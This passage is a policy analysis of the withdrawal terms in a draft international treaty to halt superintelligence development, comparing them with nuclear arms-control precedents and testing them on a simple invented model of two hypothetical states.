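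If France withdrew to race to superintelligence, as an ordinary supreme-interests clause would allow, these terms would remove its 100,000 chips before the inspectors went home. They would also make later problems much easier to detect, because a satellite picture of any large French data centre full of AI chips would be a sign that something was wrong. Without exit conditions, France would be entitled to own such data centres, and other governments would have to find out what it was running inside them.

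The article has a serious gap, however, because it requires France to cooperate during the notice period but does not make certification a condition of leaving. If France stalled for a year and kept its chips, it would be in breach of the treaty, but the text doesn't clearly keep it in. Kirgis found the same ambiguity in the NPT, where three months' notice may be only a promise rather than a condition of leaving. One more sentence could make a withdrawal take effect when 12 months have passed or when the inspectors have certified that the chips are gone, whichever is later. To prevent the council from refusing certification simply to keep France in, an outside panel could decide if the inspectors had not certified within, say, 60 days of France's request.

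Small clusters are another problem, because France's universities and companies could legally own any number of clusters of up to 16 H100s, and the specific duty to remove chips covers only larger ones. A thousand of these small clusters would cost about $500 million and, if combined after withdrawal, could perform 10^26 operations in six months. The general duty to certify that France could not train a dangerous model might cover these chips, but the inspectors would have had no reason to record them. Counting small clusters towards a national total would help, but it would require a census of chips in ordinary laboratories.

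The general duty may also be too broad. It would bar France from deploying "systems above the Agreement thresholds", and many AI models that members could go on using, such as DeepSeek-V3, took more than 10^24 operations to train. On a literal reading, French hospitals and banks would have to stop running models that German ones could keep. This would punish France for leaving but do little to prevent a race, because a country with no large clusters could not easily turn an old model into a superintelligence.

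The draft does not provide for payment either. France's 100,000 H100s cost roughly $3 billion at 2025 prices, and private companies would own many of them. The other parties could buy the chips or hold them in trust for a few years in case France came back. Half of the states that leave international organizations return, and holding the chips would give France another reason to.

The conditions would be hardest to apply to the United States and China, the two states that matter most. If the United States withdrew, China's officials and the technical body would have to supervise the removal of every large AI cluster on American soil. The council would have to approve where the clusters went, and since it decides by consensus, the United States could veto every destination. It could still destroy the chips instead, but it is hard to imagine an American government doing that when it was leaving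 the treaty to use them.

### Force after withdrawal

In an unusual passage of the article, departing states acknowledge that cooperating over their chips helps the others avoid using Article XII. Scher and colleagues explain that they want exit conditions to make force less likely, because no country, inside or outside the treaty, could be allowed to build superintelligence.

Article XII allows any party to act against a state or group if the party has credible evidence that the target is working towards superintelligence or intends to begin imminently. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans, asset freezes or an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or destroy them in a military attack. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions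 on which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues spell all this out because they think deterrence works better if everyone knows the consequences, and because written limits make abuse harder. They have a point, since Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites without any such article, and a written duty to state the conditions for stopping the attacks would have been an improvement.

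Several of the limits would protect France less after it left. It could no longer use the dispute procedure to complain about the misuse of Protective Actions. Members also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as an act of aggression. Article XV leaves a former member exposed to attack but does not extend that promise past withdrawal, so France would be free to regard an attack as the start of a war. France also has nuclear weapons, and few governments would bomb a French data centre even on excellent evidence. The threat of attack would be more believable against a country without nuclear weapons, which makes Article XII least useful against the states best able to build a superintelligence.

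The legal basis for using force is also uncertain. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is much harder to fit into that exception. Charter obligations prevail over those of any other treaty, so states could not create a new right to use force by treaty. The Security Council could authorize an attack, but France is a permanent member and would veto it.

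Scher and colleagues cite the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for Protective Actions after withdrawal. Those sanctions show that a state can't escape all consequences by leaving a treaty. But the Security Council has power over every UN member, whether or not it has signed the NPT, while the coalition in the MIRI draft would act on its own authority against a country that had left. Scher and colleagues also admit that the sanctions did not stop North Korea.

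### Disabling the chips from outside

All these conditions depend on the departing state handing over its chips or on others taking them by force. In their notes, Scher and colleagues mention some stronger methods that depend on neither. They left these out to keep to minimal methods of deterrence, but they think such methods already exist or would need only a little investment.

The United States and China could install switches in each other's large clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's chips. Neither could then leave and race unless it first found a way to disable the other's switch. But each would fear that the other might use its switch in a quarrel over something else, such as Taiwan, or that hackers might trigger it. A government that thought the other was about to press its switch would also have a reason to press its own. The arrangement would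 at least be mutual between the United States and China. If the council held a switch for France's chips and France held none for the council members' chips, the switch would be another power that a French government might want protection from.

Alternatively, manufacturers could build a lock into every new AI chip so that it worked only while several parties regularly renewed its licence. If France left, the others would stop renewing. This seems safer than a switch because nobody would have to send a signal to a hostile country's data centre, and chips that France had disconnected would stop when their licences expired. The length of the licence would limit how much computing France could do after leaving. With 100,000 chips it could do about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in a week, so a weekly licence would stop it a quarter of the way to 10^26 operations, while a monthly one would let it finish.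 Older chips would have no lock, but if computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, they would make up only about 15 percent of the total after two years.

If every party had to agree to renew a licence, any one of them could shut down everybody's hospitals, and if only the United States and China had to agree, those two would have power over all the others. If a licence lapsed only when a large majority refused to renew it, members would be protected from blackmail, but a departing state with allies would be harder to stop. Any lock is also vulnerable because the state holds the chips and has years to study them.

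Countries could also keep their most important AI hardware abroad. If France's chips were in Norway, the Norwegian government would need no special electronics to seize or destroy them when France withdrew. But French hospitals would have to send their patients' data over the border, and the chips' safety would depend on Norway's own commitment to the treaty. Host countries would also gain a good deal of influence over the countries whose chips they held. Still, this is the method that an ordinary government could understand and check for itself, and it could suit countries that already rent much of their computing power from foreign companies.

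### The plan of 1946

The first proposal for international control of nuclear energy was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published in March 1946. A panel of experts led by David Lilienthal, and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, prepared it for a committee under Dean Acheson, then the American under secretary of state. The report concluded that inspectors could not keep nations from making bombs if those nations owned the dangerous plants themselves. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the plants that made weapons material, and leave safer work, such as research with small reactors, to governments and companies.

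The panel knew that a government could still send soldiers into a plant on its territory. It proposed spreading the plants among nations so that a country that seized its own would not get a decisive lead. A seizure would have no innocent explanation, so it would clearly warn the other nations, which would have their own plants to respond with. The panel relied on this balance and did not ask a country that broke away to give anything up.

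This would not work for AI chips in anything like their present numbers. If an authority shared the world's AI computing power equally among 20 countries, each would host the equivalent of a million H100s, and a government that seized its share could do 10^26 operations in about three days. In 1946 a country that seized a plant would still have needed time to turn the material into an arsenal of bombs, and the others could have used that time to respond. The balance was also meant to preserve deterrence. Several countries with bombs can deter each other, but if several countries resume work on superintelligence, the halt is over.

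International ownership may still be worth copying. If the authority owned the chips and leased them to members, France would return the chips when it left, and its companies would not lose an investment. If France kept them, it would have to seize them openly, as a government would have had to seize a plant under the 1946 plan, and nobody would need to interpret a withdrawal letter about supreme interests. But ownership would also give the authority a large business to run, which is hard to justify if members worry about its power.

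Spreading the system across countries could help if each country held a different part rather than an equal share of the same part. A country with chips could do little alone if it needed licences from a second country and replacement parts from a third. The chip industry is already somewhat like this, since American designs rely on Dutch machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories.

Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN in June 1946, added swift punishment for violators and ruled out using the veto to protect them. The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned first and refused the plan.

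### Who would sign

In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, one reader called the withdrawal terms "undercooked" and asked what superpower would sign away powers it could never take back, given that the Soviet Union had refused something similar after the Second World War. A co-author replied that governments would negotiate this part heavily, that he had no particular expertise in it, and that he was not confident in the specific terms. He expected some world leaders to be very worried about superintelligence by then. The coalition would be keeping chips from countries outside it, so a government that joined would have chips to run existing models, while one that stayed out would either have no chips or risk the coalition disrupting its work. He thought leaving would therefore not look very attractive.

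If he is right, exit conditions would take from France only what it would have lost anyway by staying out, so they should do little to discourage it from signing. But this argument depends on a coalition that already exists and is strong enough to cut off everyone else. It does not explain why the United States and China, the countries the reader mainly asked about, would start one. It also makes a government's consent to the terms look less voluntary, which will matter when a later government wants to leave.

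Harsh exit terms make France's threat to leave much weaker once it has signed. In the earlier example from the model by Daßler and colleagues, the council could take 14 from a France that did not want to race if the treaty had no withdrawal clause, and 10 if it had one. If the clause also made France surrender chips worth 6 to it, the council could take 16 before France preferred to leave. France would then be less protected than with no clause, because without one it could have left unlawfully and kept its chips.

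A few countries would bear most of the loss. Many states have no large clusters and would have little hardware to hand over. The Netherlands would have to remove or scrap its advanced chipmaking equipment, presumably including the machines that ASML builds for export, and South Korea would have to do the same with its most advanced chip factories. The council is most likely to listen to a threat to leave from one of these two governments, but Article XV would make leaving ruinous for them.

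But states also have an interest in terms that make leaving hard. In the same online discussion, an advocate of Plan A, who would rather slow AI development than halt it for decades, said that such regimes had often broken down in war games, and he strongly favoured making them harder to leave. A member that expects others to leave at will will hesitate to give up its own AI programme, so a treaty that is easy to leave could also fail to attract members.

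The conditions could be gentler without being much weaker, because a state that leaves to race needs different things from one that leaves over a grievance. To race, France needs physical control of a large number of chips and freedom from inspection. To teach in French with its own school model, it needs a modest amount of computing and relief from an unreasonable inspector. So the treaty could require the chips to move abroad but guarantee France monitored access to them for as long as it kept within the limits. It could also require that France be paid for the chips and get them back if it rejoined. These terms would mean some expense and inconvenience for an aggrieved France, but they would deny a racing France the uninspected chips it had left to get.

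### Leaving the inspectors but not the ban

A treaty could also let a state leave the authority without leaving the ban. The MIRI draft ties the two together, so a government that can no longer tolerate the inspectors must also give up its promise not to build superintelligence. The nuclear system separates them, so in the IAEA's view North Korea still had to accept inspections after it left the agency in 1994.

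An AI version would need two treaties. In the first, the parties would accept the limits on training and agree that someone must verify them. This treaty would have unlimited duration and exit conditions as strict as those in Article XV. The second would set up the monitoring authority, and a member could leave it on a few months' notice if it had arranged for another qualified body to inspect it. The old inspectors would stay until the new ones had started work, so that the member would never go uninspected.

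Regional inspectors already exist. In the NPT Preparatory Committee's summary, the parties acknowledge that the European Atomic Energy Community and a joint agency of Brazil and Argentina help build mutual confidence. Both work alongside the IAEA rather than replacing it, but they show that neighbours can inspect each other competently. France could leave the authority and accept European inspectors, whom it might trust more than American or Chinese ones. The Vienna Group's fallback safeguards are related, though the group wanted them for states that had left the NPT altogether.

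This arrangement would give France a credible threat. If the authority behaved badly, France could leave, and the authority would lose a member and its direct access to French data centres, but the ban would survive. The arrangement would also make a state's motives clearer. A government that objected only to the inspectors could change inspectors, so one that insisted on leaving the ban itself would need a good explanation. Other governments could reasonably treat a notice of withdrawal from the ban as a warning of a race, even though they couldn't prove it.

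A state that wanted to cheat would look for the most lenient inspectors. The first treaty would therefore have to set minimum standards, such as how often inspectors visit and what they record, and keep challenge inspections under the control of all the parties. Someone would also have to decide whether a new inspectorate met the standards. If the Executive Council decided, it could refuse every alternative, and France would have no other inspectorate to join. The parties could approve a few inspectorates when they signed, or leave the decision to the kind of outside panel that might rule on a refused training run.

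Washington and Beijing would probably resist this. China, for one, would not be happy to rely on European inspectors to learn about French data centres. A compromise might leave the chip register and remote monitoring with the central authority and let a dissatisfied member replace only the on-site inspectors. Inspectors who copy models or bully researchers would then lose access to that country, while the instruments that count its chips stayed in place. The authority would also keep its power to refuse training runs, which is the power that would matter for France's school model, unless the treaty moved that decision to the new inspectors too.

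## Testing four draft clauses on two cases

A drafter can test a withdrawal clause on two hypothetical states, one with a fair complaint and one that intends to race to develop AI. A good clause would make the first state's threat to leave believable and keep the second from leaving. This report has so far used France as the example for both cases, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with two countries.

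State A has about ten million people and 1,000 H100 chips, mostly in hospitals and universities. Its researchers want to train a model that finds tumours in scans. The run would take 5 × 10^22 operations, or about a day and a half on A's chips. At that size, the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector. A hands over all its training code and lets the monitoring authority's staff see the patient data under supervision. One of the two inspectors withholds approval, and the draft doesn't require a reason. The director-general tries to use a provision that exempts medical technology, but the same inspector's government vetoes the exemption. A few months later, a company in that inspector's country starts selling a tumour detector that looks very like A's.

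A cannot prove that anyone leaked its code. The draft bars inspectors from carrying data out of a training facility, but Washington and Beijing still receive whatever the authority learns. If A used the dispute procedure, the government it suspects could block any Executive Council finding against itself.

State B is a major power with a million H100s and a seat on that council. It has no complaint about the inspectors. Its leaders now believe they could control a superintelligence and want to build one first.

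### The rule each state follows

The model that follows is the author's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A puts up with harm *h* if it stays. If it leaves, it loses access to chips and AI services worth *b* and suffers sanctions and other penalties worth *s*. So A leaves if

h > b + s.

B loses the same things by leaving, but it hopes for a prize. If *p* is its chance of reaching superintelligence before anyone stops it, and *r* is what its leaders think that would be worth, B leaves if

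p × r > b + s.

Suppose first that a departing state keeps its chips, as it would under a clause like the NPT's. It then loses little by leaving, mainly the supply of new chips, so b = 1 and s = 1. Let A's harm be 3, B's chance of success 0.5 and the prize 20. A leaves because 3 is greater than 2, and B leaves because 0.5 × 20 = 10 is also greater than 2.

Under the MIRI draft, both states would have to surrender their large clusters. This is a much larger loss, so b = 5, and B's chance of success falls to 0.05 because it has almost nothing left to race with. A now compares 3 with 6 and B compares 1 with 6, so both stay.

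A treaty with no right to leave doesn't take away anyone's chips, so b is still 1 and B's chance is still 0.5. But any departure is a breach, which the other parties can punish more freely. If that raises s to 3, a party that leaves loses 4.

| Clause | Cost of leaving (b + s) | State A, with a grievance | State B, which means to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT type: 3 months' notice, chips kept | 1 + 1 = 2 | Leaves (3 against 2) | Leaves (10 against 2) |
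| Finke: 4 months' notice, five-year term, chips kept | 1 + 1 = 2 | Leaves (3 against 2) | Leaves (10 against 2), or lets the treaty expire |
| MIRI draft: 12 months' notice, chips surrendered | 5 + 1 = 6 | Stays (3 against 6) | Stays (1 against 6) |
| No right to leave, chips kept | 1 + 3 = 4 | Stays (3 against 4) | Leaves anyway (10 against 4) |

A ban on leaving does worst because it keeps in the state with the grievance but doesn't stop the racer from leaving. Setting the extra penalties at 3 hardly affects this, since any loss from leaving between 3 and 10 gives the same result, and few coalitions could impose a loss above 10 on a major power.

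The test is a little unfair to Finke, whose four months are meant for a different danger, an outsider catching up with the signatories. The five-year term does change how both states behave near its end. If A's harm of 3 builds up evenly over the five years, staying for the last year harms it by only 0.6, so A would rather wait than accept sanctions of 1. B would also wait, because it can refuse to extend the treaty without penalty. Even if its rivals' freedom from the treaty cut its chance of winning to 0.2, the gamble would be worth 4 to it.

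Only the MIRI draft keeps B in, but it gives A less protection from the authority. Under an NPT-type clause, A leaves once the authority does it more than 2 units of harm. Under the MIRI draft, the authority could double its current harm to A, from 3 units to 6, before A had a reason to leave. Waiving sanctions for a state with a proven grievance would not help A, because losing the chips would by itself hurt A more than the authority does.

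### How far the result depends on the numbers

The length of the notice period matters less than whether B surrenders its chips. If B keeps its chips and loses 2 by leaving, it prefers to stay only if its chance of success is below one in ten. A year's notice would reduce its chance that far only if other governments used the year to stop B, by cutting off its supplies or threatening its data centres.

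The clause also works only if B surrenders the chips. B could give notice but refuse to hand over a million chips, leaving the others to try to take them by force. If they failed, B would be 8 better off than if it had stayed, and if they succeeded, it would be 5 worse off. B will refuse unless it thinks they have more than a three in five chance of succeeding, and no government has much reason to expect those odds against a major power with nuclear weapons.

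"Stays" in the table means only that B does not withdraw. B could remain a member and race in secret, losing its chips and facing sanctions only if somebody caught it. With the same numbers, and assuming an undetected project succeeds half the time, B would cheat unless the chance of detection was again above about three in five. Since B could veto a challenge inspection of itself, the other members would have to rely mostly on their spies to reach that chance of detection.

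The prize, r, is the hardest number to defend. A government that expected a superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might put r at 100. B's gamble without its chips would then be worth 5, just under the 6 it would lose by leaving. If r were 120, the two would be equal. A government that feared that a superintelligence would kill everyone would put r below zero and stay under any clause. So the same clause could be far stricter than necessary under one president and too weak under the next.

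### Finding terms that tell the two apart

A leaves and B stays only if the penalty for leaving is greater than B's expected gain and less than the harm to A. If B has to give up its chips, the penalty must be between 1 and 3. If B keeps them, no penalty meets both conditions, because B expects to gain 10 from its gamble and the harm to A is 3.

Trade economists have a similar result for escape clauses in tariff agreements, which a country can use if it accepts an agreed penalty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, find that the penalty should be neither so low that countries escape all the time nor so high that they never do and the agreement risks collapse. In their model, political pressure rises and falls in both countries. An AI treaty, however, has two kinds of member that want different things, and a penalty that suits one can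 be wrong for the other.

Surrendering the chips lowers B's chance of success but also increases A's loss. Access to chips abroad would avoid most of that loss, and would suit an aggrieved France. If rented chips cut the loss from 5 to 1.5, A's total loss from leaving is 2.5, so A leaves and B still stays.

Whether A could rent anything depends on how the coalition treats outsiders in general. The notes on chip production by If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, point out that outsiders barred from owning chips could still use monitored chips in member countries over the internet. They add that members could forbid this too, along with access to AI models. A coalition that wants every country to join has a reason to treat outsiders harshly, which would also make it hard for A to leave.

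Rented access also has weaknesses. B could rent through front companies and use existing models to help with its research, though on monitored machines. A would depend on its provider, and a council member that had already blocked A's tumour model could press the host country to cut off A's hospitals as well.

### Lighter terms for states with little computing power

A treaty could let small owners keep their chips when they leave, for example by exempting any state that has never held more than 1,000 H100s. A run of 10^26 operations would take about eight years on that many chips, so a small state that left would have almost no chance of winning a race. A would leave at a cost of 2 and keep its hospital computers, while B would still have to give up its million chips.

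The IAEA has long made a concession of this kind. Its small quantities protocol excuses a state with very little nuclear material from hosting inspections, and Saudi Arabia had one in force when it broke ground on its first research reactor in November 2018, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). The concession is supposed to end when a state's programme grows, and the Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia, IAEA Discuss Safeguards* gives the trigger as the arrival of nuclear material and the operation of a reactor. Grossi has called these protocols a "weakness" and urged the dozens of states that still have them to amend or give them up, VOA reported. Saudi Arabia's protocol ended only on 31 December 2024, according to the IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

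The nuclear version is flawed because exempt states host no inspectors who might notice that they have outgrown the exemption. An AI treaty can avoid this by subjecting small member states to the same inspections as other members and easing only their terms of withdrawal.

Small states could still abuse the exemption together. If ten of them left in the same month and pooled their chips, they could finish a training run in under ten months that would take one of them eight years. A major power might even arrange this by giving money and engineers to a client state that had left. Drafters could count the chips of states that leave within a year of each other as one total, though that would penalize A if a neighbour left for reasons of its own. The limit would also need to fall as algorithms improve. After one year of sixfold progress, A's 1,000 chips could match today's 10^26 run in about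 16 months.

### Leaving the agency and staying under the ban

If a state may change its inspectors but must keep its promise not to build superintelligence, leaving does it little harm. Suppose changing inspectors does A 0.5 units of harm. A would make the change even if it removed only the 1 unit of harm caused by leaks and left the 2 units caused by the refusal to approve its model.

B would also be tempted to switch, because it loses so little by leaving that even a small advantage would be enough. With a prize of 20, B gains by switching if the new inspectors raise its chance of racing undetected by more than 2.5 percentage points. The minimum standards for a new inspectorate would therefore have to ensure that it detects racing almost as reliably as the old one.

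Iran's record suggests that B would ask to keep the cameras in its declared data centres but end the search for hidden ones, which is the part of the monitoring that could catch it. The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement, gives the IAEA extra powers such as snap inspections at undeclared locations. Iran applied it from 2016 to 2021 under its deal with the major powers, as Al-Monitor (2026) notes, and then stopped without leaving the NPT. A treaty should therefore let a state replace the people who search its territory but never stop the searches. A would lose nothing under this rule, since its complaint is about who sees its code.

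### A vote to suspend one power

A would not need to leave if the other parties could suspend the one power that was harming it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* has a narrow rule of this type. When one state requests a challenge inspection of another, the convention's executive council has 12 hours to stop it by a three-quarter majority if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither state takes part in the decision. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. Afterwards, the council can consider whether a state that abused its right to request an inspection should bear some of the cost.

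The AI treaty could allow a similar vote on, for instance, the refusal of medical training runs below 10^24 operations, or the sharing of one country's code with Washington and Beijing. All the parties would have to vote, because the MIRI draft's council starts with two members. Under the convention's rule, the one that A accuses would be excluded and the other would decide alone. Each suspension should lapse after perhaps six months unless the parties renewed it.

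B would use such a vote to suspend challenge inspections. It has allies and money, and it needs the suspension only for as long as its secret run takes. A three-quarter majority would make this difficult, but it would also make it difficult for A, a country of ten million people, to win a suspension, because few governments would offend a superpower to help it. It would be better to exempt the inspections, the chip register and the ban above 10^24 operations from any vote, and let a simple majority suspend the rest. Inspectors would then stay in B's data centres even if B won every vote it called.

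### Reducing the harm instead

All these devices make it easier for A to leave or push back. The treaty could also reduce the harm to A. In the model, if that harm falls from 3 to 1, A stays under every clause in the table, including the NPT type. The drafters can then make exit as hard for B as they like without trapping anyone who has a good reason to leave.

An earlier version of the MIRI draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, partly did this. It has a nearly identical withdrawal article, but a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the parties. Most decisions need a simple majority. An application to train a model is approved if the agency does not answer within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline and the state can appeal against long delays. Exemptions for medical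 technology need two-thirds of the council. The agency keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation.

A would do much better under that text, because no single government could veto its tumour model and its code would stay with the agency. B would do worse, because a majority could approve an inspection of its territory. But B might flood the agency with harmless-looking applications and hope that one got through unread, and a council of 15 gives it more members to bribe or frighten. The bigger problem is that the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted, and the treaty probably needs their support before it can protect anyone else.

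### Questions to put to a draft

1. How many chips will a state still have on the day it is free, and how long would a run of 10^26 operations take on them?
2. Does the state stay bound until somebody has confirmed that the rest are gone, and who could take them if it refused?
3. What computing power can a former member still rent, and which government could cut it off?
4. How much harm could the authority do to a small member before that member would be better off outside?
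5. If an inspector refuses a training run, who can overrule the refusal, and does the inspector's own government have a vote?
6. Can a state get rid of the one power it objects to without leaving the ban?
7. Which powers can no vote suspend?
8. What would a state that meant to race do with each concession made to a state with a grievance?
9. Could a member do better by cheating than by leaving, and can it block an inspection of itself?
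10. Who can change the answers to these questions after everyone has signed?
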